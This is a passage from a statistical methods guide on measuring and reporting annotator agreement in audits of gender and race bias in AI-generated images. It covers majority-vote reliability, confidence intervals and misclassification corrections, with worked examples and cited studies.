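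The researchers handled the videos' storylines better. The coders agreed poorly about which videos showed depression getting worse, so the researchers merged those videos with the ones that showed no change. Kappa for recovery versus no recovery was 0.69, with 85% observed agreement. The first coder saw recovery in 78% of the app's videos and 14% of the others, a gap of 64 percentage points. Even if all 15 disputed videos counted against this finding, the gap would be 34 points.

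### When disagreement is itself a finding

The researchers suspect that the coders disagreed about race because many of Sora's figures looked biracial or ethnically ambiguous. If so, excluding race removed an interesting result. But disagreement between two coders can't establish that a face is ambiguous, because one of them may use "Latino" more readily than the other. The researchers' standard list of races also had no biracial category. To show that the figures are ambiguous, the researchers would need to add that category, recruit more annotators and find that those annotators split over the same figures.

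Low agreement is a finding when the study is about how people see the images and the same pattern of disagreement appears when the labeling is repeated. If the annotators in cities A and B gave the same answers a month later, and more annotators in each city gave similar answers, the team could report that viewers in A see most of these faces as Latino and viewers in B see most of them as White. Averaging the four annotators' labels would give 50% Latino, which isn't what viewers in either city see.

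Researchers can't draw conclusions that depend on labels with low agreement. Coders disagreed about the race of nearly a third of the figures Sora generated, so their labels couldn't support a claim that the app showed 10 percentage points fewer Black people than the developer interface, or that the two showed equal proportions. Because the study excluded race, it left open whether Sora's depictions of depression are racially biased.

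## Reporting reliability with majority-vote labels

The Sora 2 study took its results from one coder's labels, so the kappa between its two coders described the kind of label it reported. Most studies of perceived identity merge several annotators' answers into one label before reporting results. For the 100 portraits, the merged labels are 71 "man", 25 "woman" and 2 "unclear", and 2 portraits have no majority. The alpha of 0.712 measures how well one annotator's answers match another's, but a reader of the merged results needs to know whether three new annotators would produce the same majority labels.

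Majority-vote labels are usually more reproducible than labels from a single annotator, because two annotators can outvote a third who makes a mistake. The size of the improvement depends on why annotators disagree, and for some faces voting doesn't help at all.

### k-rater reliability

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers who use merged ratings are wrong to report agreement between individual annotators. They define k-rater reliability as the chance-corrected agreement between two sets of labels, each merged from k annotators. Any coefficient works, because each merged label takes the place of an individual one. For the portraits, the team would hire three new annotators, merge their answers by the same rule and calculate kappa between the original and new merged labels.

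Wong and Paritosh tested the idea on WordSim-353, a benchmark in which 13 people rated how similar the words in each of 353 pairs are. Researchers who use it rely only on the mean of the 13 ratings. Wong and Paritosh couldn't bring back the original raters after nearly twenty years, so they collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair on Amazon Mechanical Turk and compared them. They also tried two methods that don't need a second set:

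- **Bootstrap.** For each word pair, draw 13 ratings at random from the existing 13, with replacement, and take their mean. Repeat this to get further simulated sets, and measure how well the sets agree.
- **Intraclass correlation.** Averaging k ratings divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the mean is V / (V + E/k), where V is the variance between items and E is the error variance of one rating.

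| Ratings compared | Method | Original ratings | New ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Intraclass correlation | 0.590 | |
| Single | Replication | | 0.574 |
| Mean of 13 | Intraclass correlation | 0.950 | |
| Mean of 13 | Bootstrap | 0.953 | 0.943 |
| Mean of 13 | Replication | | 0.940 |

The methods give very similar results. A reader who saw only the single-rating figure of 0.59 might be misled into rejecting a benchmark whose published scores are highly reproducible.

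In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) report reliability for both single grades and panel means. They hired 46 people to grade how relevant documents were to search queries, with at least three people grading each document. Alpha for a single grade was 0.571, which they note is below the level Krippendorff treats as reliable. The intraclass correlation for the panel means used in their analysis was 0.802. They also used majority verdicts on which of two ranking systems did better. They report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.421 for the individual choices but no matching coefficient for the verdicts.

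That gap is common because nobody has an equivalent formula for calculating the reliability of a majority vote from the reliability of individual labels. Wong and Paritosh know of no such coefficient and list finding one as an open problem.

They recommend reporting the reliability of both single ratings and the mean rating. They expect some readers to be uneasy about a team that raises reliability by hiring more people instead of writing better instructions. That unease seems justified, because even if single ratings have a reliability of only 0.20, the mean of 40 reaches 0.91, and a reader who saw only the second figure wouldn't know how little individual annotators agreed.

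The bootstrap needs many labels per item. Wong and Paritosh consider even 13 rather few, and three are not enough. If the team resamples the three labels of each portrait and treats "no majority" as a category of its own, the kappa between two simulated sets of votes is 0.82. This value is unreliable because the same procedure applied to single labels gives 0.81, when the real value is 0.71. The error comes from the 81 unanimous portraits. Resampling "man, man, man" can only produce "man", so the method assumes that no new annotator would ever disagree about them.

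### The Spearman–Brown formula describes averages

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula in 1910 that predicts the reliability of an average of k ratings from the reliability r of one:

reliability of the average = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Wong and Paritosh found that the Spearman-Brown formula tracked their results up to 13 ratings per item, even when they estimated r, the reliability of a single rating, from only two ratings per item. The formula is useful for deciding how many raters to hire. For example, *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings made by language models, cites an earlier collection of human drawings in which single creativity ratings had a reliability of 0.39. The formula gives a reliability of 0.84 for the average of eight ratings.

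It is tempting to put a kappa into the formula and report the result for majority votes. The model in which each annotator independently misreads 5% of faces shows why this is wrong. A majority of three is wrong only when at least two annotators are wrong:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.7%. If half the faces are women, kappa between two such votes is (1 − 2 × 0.00725)² = 0.97, but the Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.93. If 5% are women, kappa is 0.87 and the formula predicts 0.71.

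The formula is correct, but it describes the share of annotators who answered "woman", which can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A single mistake changes that share by a third and leaves the vote unchanged. *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* (Kraemer, 1979) likewise applies the formula to averages, and suggests using the proportion of yes answers for repeated yes-or-no diagnoses. Kraemer says that a kappa of 0.45 may be close to the best achievable at the engineers' error rate and prevalence, and recommends several observations per subject as one remedy.

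### When annotators misread the same faces

These calculations assume that annotators make mistakes independently. If instead the same 10% of faces are hard for everyone, and each annotator guesses between two labels at random for those faces, each will get about 5% of all faces wrong. The majority of three random guesses is as random as a single guess, so voting does not improve the labels.

| How annotators err | Share of women | Kappa, single labels | Kappa, votes of three | Average of three (Spearman–Brown) |
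|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 50% | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Independent slips | 5% | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Same hard faces | 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Same hard faces | 5% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

So the Spearman–Brown formula can underestimate or overestimate the reliability of a majority vote, and a team can't tell which from kappa alone. Real annotators probably make both kinds of error.

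Shared stereotypes are a bigger problem for majority voting than random guesses, because they push annotators in the same direction. In *Looking the Part*, Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011) showed people faces that varied in small steps from White to Black, with business or janitor's clothes. Participants were more likely to categorise a face as Black when it was shown with janitor's clothes and as White with business clothes. The effect grew as the face became more ambiguous. In an audit that compares generated janitors with generated CEOs, all three annotators would see the same clothes, so a majority vote can't remove a bias they share about what those clothes suggest.

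Majority voting can even strengthen a leaning that annotators share. Freeman and colleagues' participants categorised the most ambiguous face as Black 60–70% of the time. If the true figure is 65%, then 72% of three-person panels and 83% of nine-person panels will label that face "Black". The larger panel's label is more reproducible, but it doesn't show that about a third of observers saw the face as White.

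The dependable way to measure k-rater reliability for votes is therefore to collect a second set of votes, at least for a sample. A team that can't do this could replace the vote in its analysis with the share of annotators who chose "woman". In the portraits, kappa for single labels is 0.822, from which the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.93 for that share. The formula applies because the share is an average, provided that new annotators come from the same pool.

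### Rules for votes, ties and abstentions

"Majority vote" can mean several things once annotators are allowed to abstain. The 100 portraits come out differently under three rules:

| Rule | Man | Woman | Unclear | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of all answers | 71 | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| More than half of the substantive labels | 72 | 25 | 0 | 3 |
| All three answers match | 60 | 20 | 1 | 19 |

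Counting only substantive labels changes the result for just two portraits, but one of them is the UUM portrait, which is labeled "man" based on one annotator's answer even though the other two said they couldn't tell. If abstentions are common, many "majority" labels could depend on one person's answer. The first rule allows "unclear" to be the majority label, which makes more sense when annotators abstain because the face really is unclear. A team that uses the second rule should at least require two matching substantive labels.

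The unanimity rule, which PubFig used, produces very reliable labels by discarding every portrait on which annotators disagreed, but the 19 portraits it discards are the ones a reader would most want to know about.

A fourth annotator doesn't create a majority for the two MWU portraits. If she answers "man", only two of the four annotators agree. The team then has to recruit a fifth annotator or accept the most common answer, and it should report which it did. Breaking ties at random is the worst option for reliability, because a repeat of the study could break them differently. It would be simpler to keep "no majority" as a separate result, since it accurately describes these portraits' votes.

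Many teams save money by collecting two labels and asking a third annotator only when they differ. This gives the same majority votes as always asking all three, as long as the third annotator answers independently, because a third label can't change the result when the first two match. The first two annotators would differ on about 13 of the portraits, so the team would need about 213 labels instead of 300.

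Collecting a third label only when the first two annotators disagree complicates the agreement figure. If the third label matches one of the first two, one of the three pairs of labels on that portrait agrees, where before none did. The extended version of Fleiss' kappa averages over portraits and would rise from 0.71 to about 0.79. Krippendorff's alpha would stay at about 0.71, because it gives more weight to portraits with more labels, which almost exactly offsets the extra matches. It is easier to leave the third labels out of the calculation.

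### Calculating agreement before adjudication

*AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) studied whether image generators will produce hateful pictures with animals in place of people. Annotators labeled 13,124 generated images as hateful or not. The first two annotators agreed on 96.0% of the images, and a third settled the other 521. Alpha was 0.562, calculated from the first two annotators' labels without the third's.

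A majority vote leaves one label per image, so the final labels contain no disagreement to measure. Comparing an original annotator's labels with the final ones isn't an independent check of reliability, because that annotator's votes helped decide them. If each of the first two annotators was outvoted in half of the 521 disputes, alpha between either of them and the final labels would be about 0.77.

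Chu and colleagues explain that the earlier figure of 0.562 is low mainly because over 95% of the labels were "hateful". Their counts still give reason for caution about the rarer label, "not hateful". They imply that a second annotator repeated it only 58% of the time, and that about a third of the 540 images that ended up with this label got it from a split vote. Third annotators chose "hateful" in 52.5% of disputes over images made from text prompts, but in 81.9% of disputes over images made in conversation with a model.

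Chu and colleagues showed annotators the human version of each prompt or picture before they labelled the animal version, and note that their agreement figures apply to people with that context. The same caution applies to perceived gender. Two annotators who know that the prompt was "a nurse" may both read a masked face as a woman's, so their agreement may partly reflect the prompt.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) wrote the prompts, generated 15,000 portraits of hospital staff with six models, and classified each portrait as male or female themselves. They found the task unambiguous in nearly all cases and saw no androgynous figures. When a surgical mask or cap hid part of the face, they took a majority vote, and they report that every such vote was unanimous. They replaced 68 images that showed either no person or both a man and a woman.

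The researchers report no agreement coefficient and don't make clear whether they voted before or after discussing the images. Their main result probably holds, since all six models drew nurses only as women and annotators usually agree on gender when people are clearly visible. The labels for the masked surgeons are less certain. To measure agreement, two of the researchers could have labelled a few hundred images separately in an afternoon, with the prompts hidden.

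Discussion can expose a vague instruction or a category that two people understand differently, but the team should save the original answers first and calculate agreement from those. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, shows how to handle fields where this wasn't possible. Pairs of annotators coded 118 records, with a median kappa of 0.87 across 14 categorical fields. Fifteen free-text fields had a kappa of 1.00, but the survey warns that this reflects the entry of agreed text and is not an independent estimate of reliability.

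If a team settles all its labels by discussion, k-rater reliability would be the agreement between the labels of two groups that each held their own discussion. Agreement between individuals can't predict this group-level agreement, because one confident person may sway a group.

### Comparing a program with merged labels

Merging labels also affects how well an automatic labeller appears to perform. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with three human coders. The models generally agreed more closely with the coders' majority vote than with individual coders. According to the paper, this closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accurate labels, because a vote may override a minority reading that is just as defensible.

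In the 5% model, suppose a program makes as many errors as one human annotator on a sample that is half women. Its kappa with any one annotator is 0.81, the same as between two people, but its kappa with the majority vote of three people is 0.89. A paper that compared 0.89 with 0.81 would seem to show that the program outperforms people, even though it is only as accurate as one annotator.

*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) reports two agreement figures for an automatic system that describes generated pictures of people at work. Fleiss' kappa between three annotators was 0.89, and Cohen's kappa between the system and the annotators' merged answers was 0.822. The system's agreement is lower than the annotators' even though comparing it with merged answers gives it an advantage, so the real gap is probably wider than 0.07. A fair comparison would pair the system with each annotator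 in turn.

### Confidence intervals

With 100 portraits, the second decimal place of kappa means little, and a confidence interval makes this visible. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, recommend a bootstrap that resamples items:

1. Draw 100 portraits at random from the 100, with replacement. Keep all the labels of each portrait together.
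2. Calculate the coefficient for this new sample, including its expected agreement.
3. Repeat 1,000 times and sort the results. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

In 81 simulated settings, intervals made this way contained the true Fleiss' kappa or alpha close to 95% of the time. They did slightly worse with three annotators than with five or ten, and better with 200 items than with 50. Krippendorff's own bootstrap, which some software uses, draws from the coincidence table instead of whole items and keeps expected disagreement fixed. With 100 items, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value about 60% of the time.

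A formula is faster, but some popular software has used the wrong one. Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, shows that the variance Fleiss and colleagues published in 1979 is valid only for testing whether annotators agree at all beyond chance. It assumes that every label is random, so the value of kappa doesn't even appear in it. Gwet simulated seven raters with a true kappa of 0.56 and drew samples of 10 to 50 subjects. The 1979 formula's 95% intervals contained the true value 56–60% of the time, and those from Gwet's replacement 93–95%. For n items from a large population, the replacement is:

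variance = Σᵢ (κᵢ* − κ)² / [n(n − 1)]

κᵢ* = (Aᵢ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ) − 2(1 − κ)(Aₑᵢ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aᵢ is the agreement on item i, and Aₑᵢ is the average pooled share of the labels that item i received. For an MMU portrait, Aᵢ is 1/3 and Aₑᵢ is (0.687 + 0.687 + 0.063) / 3 = 0.479. The second term is included because expected agreement also varies from sample to sample.

For the 100 portraits, this gives a standard error of 0.057 and an interval from 0.60 to 0.82. The 1979 formula gives 0.048 and an interval from 0.62 to 0.81, which is somewhat too narrow. The formula's error grows with more annotators, because its variance with seven annotators is only a seventh of its variance with three. For alpha with "unclear" treated as missing, a similar large-sample calculation gives an interval from 0.81 to 0.98, which depends heavily on the six portraits that some annotators labelled "man" and others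 "woman".

Both methods treat items as independent. If the team generated ten variations of each of ten faces, it has closer to ten independent items than a hundred, so it should resample whole faces with all their variations.

Neither method accounts for which annotators were chosen. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) studied a related problem in tests that compare AI systems using human ratings. When its simulations modeled how each rater behaved across items, p-values rose and reliable comparisons needed more raters. On one dataset, they needed 20 raters per item instead of 9.

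### Releasing the individual labels

Readers need all 300 answers to calculate alpha, try another voting rule or see which portraits were close. They can't recover those answers from a file that lists only the merged labels (71 men, 25 women, 2 unclear and 2 without a majority).

Comparing each annotator with the majority label also shows whose views the label represents. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) made this comparison for several emotion and sentiment tasks. For "joy", the majority label matched most annotators about equally well, but for "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. Some of these low values may be due to the prevalence effect, if few items expressed disgust. A similar check on perceived race could show that one group of annotators is regularly outvoted.

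A useful file has one row per answer, with the item, an anonymous annotator number, the answer (including "unclear" and the reason for it) and whether the annotator gave it before or after any discussion. It should also record how each final label was decided. *CroissantMiner* (2026), a dataset of facts about machine-learning datasets, records this for 3,060 entries. It reports that annotators reached a majority on 95.0% and that adjudication settled 4.6%. A separate code marks entries that the lead author resolved because an extra rating came too late for the vote.

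Releasing only a log of disagreements is weaker. The public file of *Protection Is Not One Event* lists the agreed label as both coders' answers wherever the log has no entry, so a disagreement that someone forgot to log would look like agreement.

Privacy can limit what a team releases about its annotators. An anonymous ID protects one crowdworker among fifty, but not one of three researchers named on the paper. Details such as age, country and ethnicity help readers study group differences, but together they may identify someone. The team should ask annotators for permission to release these details before labeling starts, and can publish broader categories where exact ones would reveal too much.

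### A model reporting paragraph

A paper could report the following for the 100 portraits. A team with a second panel would replace the sentence on k-rater reliability with the kappa between the two sets of votes, the interval for that kappa, and the number of portraits both panels labelled.

Three annotators independently labelled each of 100 portraits "man", "woman" or "unclear", without seeing the prompt or each other's answers. We calculated agreement before merging any labels. Annotator pairs gave the same answer 86.7% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which we had chosen in advance as our main coefficient, was 0.712 with "unclear" as a category (95% CI 0.60 to 0.82) and 0.891 with "unclear" as missing (0.81 to 0.98; 98 portraits). Gwet's AC1, our sensitivity check, was 0.827 with "unclear" as a category. Of the 300 answers, 68.7% were "man", 25.0% "woman" and 6.3% "unclear". When one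 annotator answered "man", another gave the same answer 93% of the time, compared with 87% for "woman" and 21% for "unclear". Kappa for whether annotators answered "unclear" at all was 0.157. We gave each portrait the answer that at least two annotators chose, which produced 71 "man", 25 "woman" and 2 "unclear" labels. The other two portraits had no majority, and we report them separately. These coefficients describe single answers, and the k-rater reliability of the merged labels is unknown because we did not collect a second panel's votes. We publish all 300 answers with anonymous annotator numbers, and the code that merges them.

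## How disagreement changes a measured bias

A bias study might report that 5% of the generated engineers are women. How much disagreement between annotators could have changed that figure depends mainly on which mistakes they make. If they misread women and men equally often in every occupation, gaps between occupations look smaller than they are. If their mistakes follow stereotypes, the labels can show a gap that doesn't exist, even when the annotators agree perfectly.

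### Equal error rates

Let p be the true share of women in a set of portraits, where "true" means the label most observers would give. Suppose an annotator reads a woman as a man with probability f, and a man as a woman with probability g. Her "woman" labels come from the women she reads correctly and the men she misreads, so the observed share q is:

q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g = g + p(1 − f − g)

If the true share of women among the engineers is 5% and annotators mislabel 5% of women and 5% of men, single annotators label 9.5% of the engineers "woman". If annotators make errors independently, a majority vote of three is wrong only 0.7% of the time and labels 5.7% "woman".

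Half of the teachers are women, and their observed share stays at 50% because the two kinds of error cancel out. Single annotators therefore measure a gap of 40.5 points between teachers and engineers instead of 45. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for drug discovery, derives the general rule. If both groups have the same error rates, subtracting one share from the other removes g, and the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by 1 − f − g, which is 0.9 here. The errors distort ratios more than differences. Women are ten times as common among the teachers as among the engineers, but single annotators' labels make them look only five times as common.

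Equal error rates therefore can't create a gap, and they can't reverse one as long as annotators do better than chance. A team that finds a large gap despite such errors has probably understated it. But if a team is trying to show that a gap is small, ignoring the errors makes its test too lenient. If the errors shrink the gap by 10%, for example, a true gap of 11 points would be measured as 9.9 and pass a limit of 10.

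### Correcting the observed share

A team that knows both error rates can solve the equation for p:

p = (q − g) / (1 − f − g)

For the engineers, this gives (0.095 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 0.05. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, suggest that the biggest obstacle to using it is a lack of good information about the error rates. For perceived gender, the rates have to come from portraits with a trusted reference label, such as the verdict of a much larger panel. They also have to hold for the images in the study, so rates from clear studio portraits aren't suitable for small figures on a building site.

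The correction can add a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a team labels 2,000 engineers and estimates its error rates from 100 women and 100 men. The 95% interval around the corrected estimate of 5% runs from 3.6% to 6.4% if the team treats those rates as exact, and from 0.3% to 9.7% if it allows for their uncertainty. Nearly all the extra width comes from estimating g on only 100 men, because a one-point error in g moves the corrected estimate by about one point. Checking 1,000 men would narrow the interval to between 3% and 7%. In Edwards and colleagues' example, a rapid HIV test was positive for 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants, and the corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points.

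Corrected shares can be negative. A team that measures 4% women and assumes a 5% error rate each way gets a corrected share of −1.1%. In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) tested several methods on almost a million simulated data sets. The traditional 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. A Bayesian model, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 100%, and a newer interval by Lang and Reiczigel both did well.

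With several racial categories, the team needs a table of error rates that gives the chance of each label for each true category. *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (2018) corrects group shares by inverting such a table, and warns that the correction makes the estimates more variable.

The reference labels may also be wrong. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, used a program to label speakers at council meetings as officials or members of the public. They measured the program's errors against majority votes by three research assistants on 1,761 speakers, and accounted for those errors in their results. Fleiss' kappa among the assistants averaged only 0.723, even after the researchers excluded a round of labelling for low reliability. Some of the majority votes are therefore probably wrong, and the correction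 will count some of the program's correct labels as errors.

### Errors that follow a stereotype

Suppose instead that annotators label 20% of the women in pictures of engineers as men, because helmets and machinery suggest a man, but make no other mistakes. If half the engineers and half the nurses are women, the labels will show 40% women among engineers and 50% among nurses, and the team will report a 10-point gap that doesn't exist.

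Correcting with pooled error rates slightly widens the false gap. In a check sample with equal numbers of engineers and nurses, annotators miss 10% of the women overall. Dividing both measured shares of women by 0.9 gives 44% for engineers and 56% for nurses, a gap of 11 points before rounding. When error rates may differ between groups, Edwards and colleagues correct each group with its own rates.

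The table shows how little kappa says about this kind of error. In each row, half the engineers are women.

| Annotators' errors | Kappa | Women, single labels | Women, votes of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 5% slips each way | 0.81 | 50% | 50% |
| Each independently misreads 20% of women | 0.67 | 40% | 45% |
| All misread the same 20% of women | 1.00 | 40% | 40% |

The labels with perfect agreement are off by 10 points, while those with a kappa of 0.81 give the right share. Agreement only compares annotators with each other, so it can't reveal a mistake they all make. A generator that really drew 40% women could have produced the same labels.

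These labels are errors only if the reference is the label most observers would give the same person without the helmet and machinery. For a study of what viewers see in the whole picture, 40% would be the correct figure.

Experiments show that context can influence perceived gender in this way. Brielmann, Gaetano and Stolarova (2015), in *Man, You Might Look Like a Woman*, showed 228 students in Germany drawings of adults with short hair and loose clothes. Each adult appeared in three versions, with only small changes in posture: alone, beside a child, and helping the child. The students answered "male" more often than "female" in every version, but compared with the adult alone, the gap between the two answers was 32 percentage points smaller when a child was present and 39 points smaller when the adult was helping. Students could answer "I don't know" but did so only 6% to 8% of the time,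 so that option didn't prevent the effect. Portraits usually contain more gender cues than these drawings, so the effect in an audit is probably smaller.

Labels for photographs show a similar pattern. *REVISE* (2020) examined images in which the person was tiny or software found no face. Annotators had labelled 77% of these people male in COCO and 69% in Open Images, two large image collections. Male labels outnumbered female ones by 4.5 to 1 in outdoor transport scenes, but only by 1.2 to 1 in shopping and dining scenes. Some of that difference may be because the transport scenes contained more men. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) gives examples from COCO in which every caption writer described a person without visible gender cues as male.

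The effect of clothing on perceived race seems smaller. In the two experiments by Freeman and colleagues, janitor's clothes raised the odds of a "Black" answer by about 20% and 30% compared with business clothes. For an ambiguous face, that is a shift of roughly four to six percentage points. A shift of that size could explain a small racial gap between generated images of janitors and CEOs, but not a gap of 40 points.

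Error rates for gender may also depend on race. According to *The social-sensory interface*, a review of research on how people perceive others, people categorise Black faces more efficiently as male and Asian faces more efficiently as female. If this also affects accuracy, an audit could undercount Black women in particular.

### Designs that can expose shared errors

A team can test for shared errors by showing half the annotators whole pictures and the other half the same pictures cropped to the person's head. If the share of engineers labeled as women is 40% with the whole pictures and 50% with the cropped ones, but the share for nurses stays the same, the surroundings were probably influencing the labels.

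The question should not mention the occupation either. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024), a study of generated pictures of two people, identified each person to annotators by role, so the question could suggest an answer. Marking each person with a box instead would have avoided this. Blurring the background may not be enough. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) found that a model could still pick up gender information from the background when the person was covered, and from the person's size and pose when the background was removed.

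Different annotators should label the two versions, because seeing one version can affect how a person labels the other. In a small follow-up, Brielmann and colleagues showed 21 students the adults with a child first. When they later saw the adults alone, "male" answers led "female" ones by only 18 points, compared with 65 points among similar students who had seen the adults alone first. Skin tone labels can also depend on neighbouring images. Brooks, Sturman and Gwinn (2020), in *Shining a Light on Race*, cite an experiment in which the race of surrounding faces changed the perceived skin tone of the face in the middle. Showing one portrait at a time, with the occupations shuffled, is therefore safer.

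The team could measure the error rate directly with known cases. For example, it could take 50 faces that a large panel read as women without any context, edit them into pictures of engineers and mix them in with the other portraits. If annotators label 10 of the 50 "man", the error rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 33%. The team would have to do the same for men and for every other occupation it compares.

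Varied annotators help only if they don't share the stereotype. If two groups give different answers, at least one differs from the reference, but if their answers match, both may still differ from it. Male and female students responded very similarly in Brielmann and colleagues' main experiment, so balancing the panel by gender would not have removed that effect. Haliburton and colleagues also conclude that recruiting a diverse pool may not be enough. Instructions may help. For example, Schumann and colleagues showed their annotators pictures of women with short hair to counter stereotypes. The team would still need cases with known answers to find out whether such instructions worked.

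### What happens when unreadable images disappear

Dropping portraits that nobody can label may also change the result. Women make up 26.0% (25 of 96) of the invented portraits with a majority for "man" or "woman". Women would be 25% of the full set if the other four portraits all show men, and 29% if they all show women, so dropping those four changes the result by at most three percentage points.

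The effect is much larger when annotators abstain often, and more often for one group than another. Suppose half of 100 generated surgeons are women, and masks prevent annotators from judging the gender of 40% of the women but only 10% of the men. The team can label 30 women and 45 men, so it reports 40% women even though every label is correct.

Dropping portraits with disputed labels can also make a set of images look more stereotyped than it is. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), three annotators labelled the gender of each of 28,315 people in photographs. Contradictory labels were most common for children, people with hidden faces and people whose features didn't fit gender stereotypes. Excluding everyone without a consensus label would therefore remove many of the people who don't fit those stereotypes.

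In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) put unreadable images in a separate class. They generated 6,000 images from 100 gender-neutral prompts with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and Dreamlike Photoreal. Two annotators labelled each image "male", "female", "low-quality" or "other", with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. "Low-quality" covered images with no person, several people or no visible face, and images the annotators still disagreed about after discussion. It made up 12.5% of all images, ranging from 7.2% for SD3 to 18.3% for SDXL.

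Lyu and colleagues then compared automatic gender detectors with these labels. For each prompt, they divided the difference between the numbers of men and women by the total of the two, then averaged the results over prompts to get a bias score. The score is 0 if every prompt gives equal numbers and 1 if every prompt gives only one gender.

| Labels from | Clear images kept | Unreadable images removed | SDXL | SD3 | Dreamlike |
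|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | All | All | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.631 |
| CLIP, no filter | 100% | 0% | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.600 |
| CLIP-Prob, keeps only confident labels | 19% | 98% | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.801 |
| FairFace, requires a visible face | 98% | 72% | 0.763 | 0.726 | 0.596 |
| CLIP-Enhance, requires one clear face | 98% | 83% | 0.756 | 0.721 | 0.628 |

CLIP labelled every unreadable image male or female and understated the bias by 4% to 9%. CLIP-Prob removed nearly all the unreadable images but also four fifths of the clear ones. It overstated the bias of Dreamlike, the least biased generator, by 27%, which made it look like the second most biased. CLIP-Prob correctly labelled 98% of the clear images it kept, so the filtering caused the error. Part of the error probably arose because CLIP-Prob kept only about three clear images per prompt. Three images can split only 3–0 or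 2–1, so the score is at least a third even if the prompt produces men and women equally often. CLIP-Enhance, which Lyu and colleagues designed, came within 1.3% of the human score for every generator.

All the detectors in the study were more accurate for men than for women. Face++, a commercial service, correctly labelled 98.1% of men but only 77.1% of women. At those rates, it would label 39.5% of the people as women in a set that was half women, which is almost the same error as in the invented example about engineers.

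### Bounds, label shares, resampling and models

**Bounds** require no assumption about the undecided images. The team counts them all as men and then all as women. For Lyu and colleagues' three generators, this gives:

| Generator | Women among clear images | Lowest share of all images | Highest share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 15.8% | 12.9% | 31.2% |
| SD3 | 21.6% | 20.0% | 27.2% |
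| Dreamlike | 44.5% | 39.2% | 51.1% |

Dreamlike produced a larger share of women than SDXL or SD3, however the unreadable images are counted. The order of SDXL and SD3 is less certain because their ranges overlap. The upper limits are higher than necessary, since some unreadable images show no person. Bounds become uninformative when abstentions are common. At MIAP's 40% abstention rate, they would be 40 points apart. They also assume that every label is correct.

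**Label shares**, the fraction of annotators who answered "woman" for each portrait, suit a study of how often viewers see a woman. If every portrait looks like a woman to 40% of observers, the shares average 40%, but a majority vote of three annotators would label only about 35% of the portraits "woman". If annotators disagree because some make mistakes, however, shares keep errors that a majority vote would remove.

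The difference matters even more when researchers compare women with men. Suppose 80% of the women engineers smile but only 40% of the men, a gap of 40 points. In the 5% model, single labels give a gap of 20 points and majority votes of three annotators give 35. Weighting portraits by their label shares also gives 20, because the share of annotators who answer "woman" isn't the probability that the portrait shows a woman. When one of three annotators answers "woman", that probability is only 0.3%, and when two do, it is 50%.

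*ℓBISG* (2026), which predicts race from names and places of residence, argues for using probabilities. It shows that assigning each person to the most likely group shrinks measured disparities towards zero, if names are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and location. Using the correct probabilities for the engineers improves the smiling gap, but only to 37 points. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proves that weighting by probabilities can still understate a disparity.

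**Resampling** shows how much the result depends on which portraits and annotators happened to be in the study. For the 96 invented portraits with a gender label, the 95% interval around 26% runs from about 17% to 35%. This is much wider than the 25% to 29% range from the four undecided portraits, so adding portraits would reduce the uncertainty more than resolving those four. A team that corrects for errors should resample the error rates too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does both, though it assumes that its automatic judge had the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs. Resampling can't reveal an error that the annotators share, because every new sample comes from the same annotators.

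**Misclassification models** can estimate error rates from the labels alone if annotators err independently. Suppose 50 of 100 portraits of engineers show women, and three annotators each independently mislabel 20% of the women as men but label every man correctly. About 26 portraits will get three "woman" labels, 19 will get two, 5 will get one and 50 will get none. The excess of portraits with two "woman" labels over those with one suggests that annotators are missing women, and the model recovers the true 50%. If the annotators all mislabel the same women, 40 portraits get three "woman" labels and 60 get none, so the model estimates 40% women and no errors.

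### Which conclusions survive low agreement

A team without validation data can try a range of plausible error rates, as Edwards and colleagues suggest, leaving out any that could not have produced the observed share. For the engineers, whose observed share is 9.5%, the corrected shares are:

| Men read as women | If 5% of women are read as men | If 20% of women are read as men |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 11.9% |
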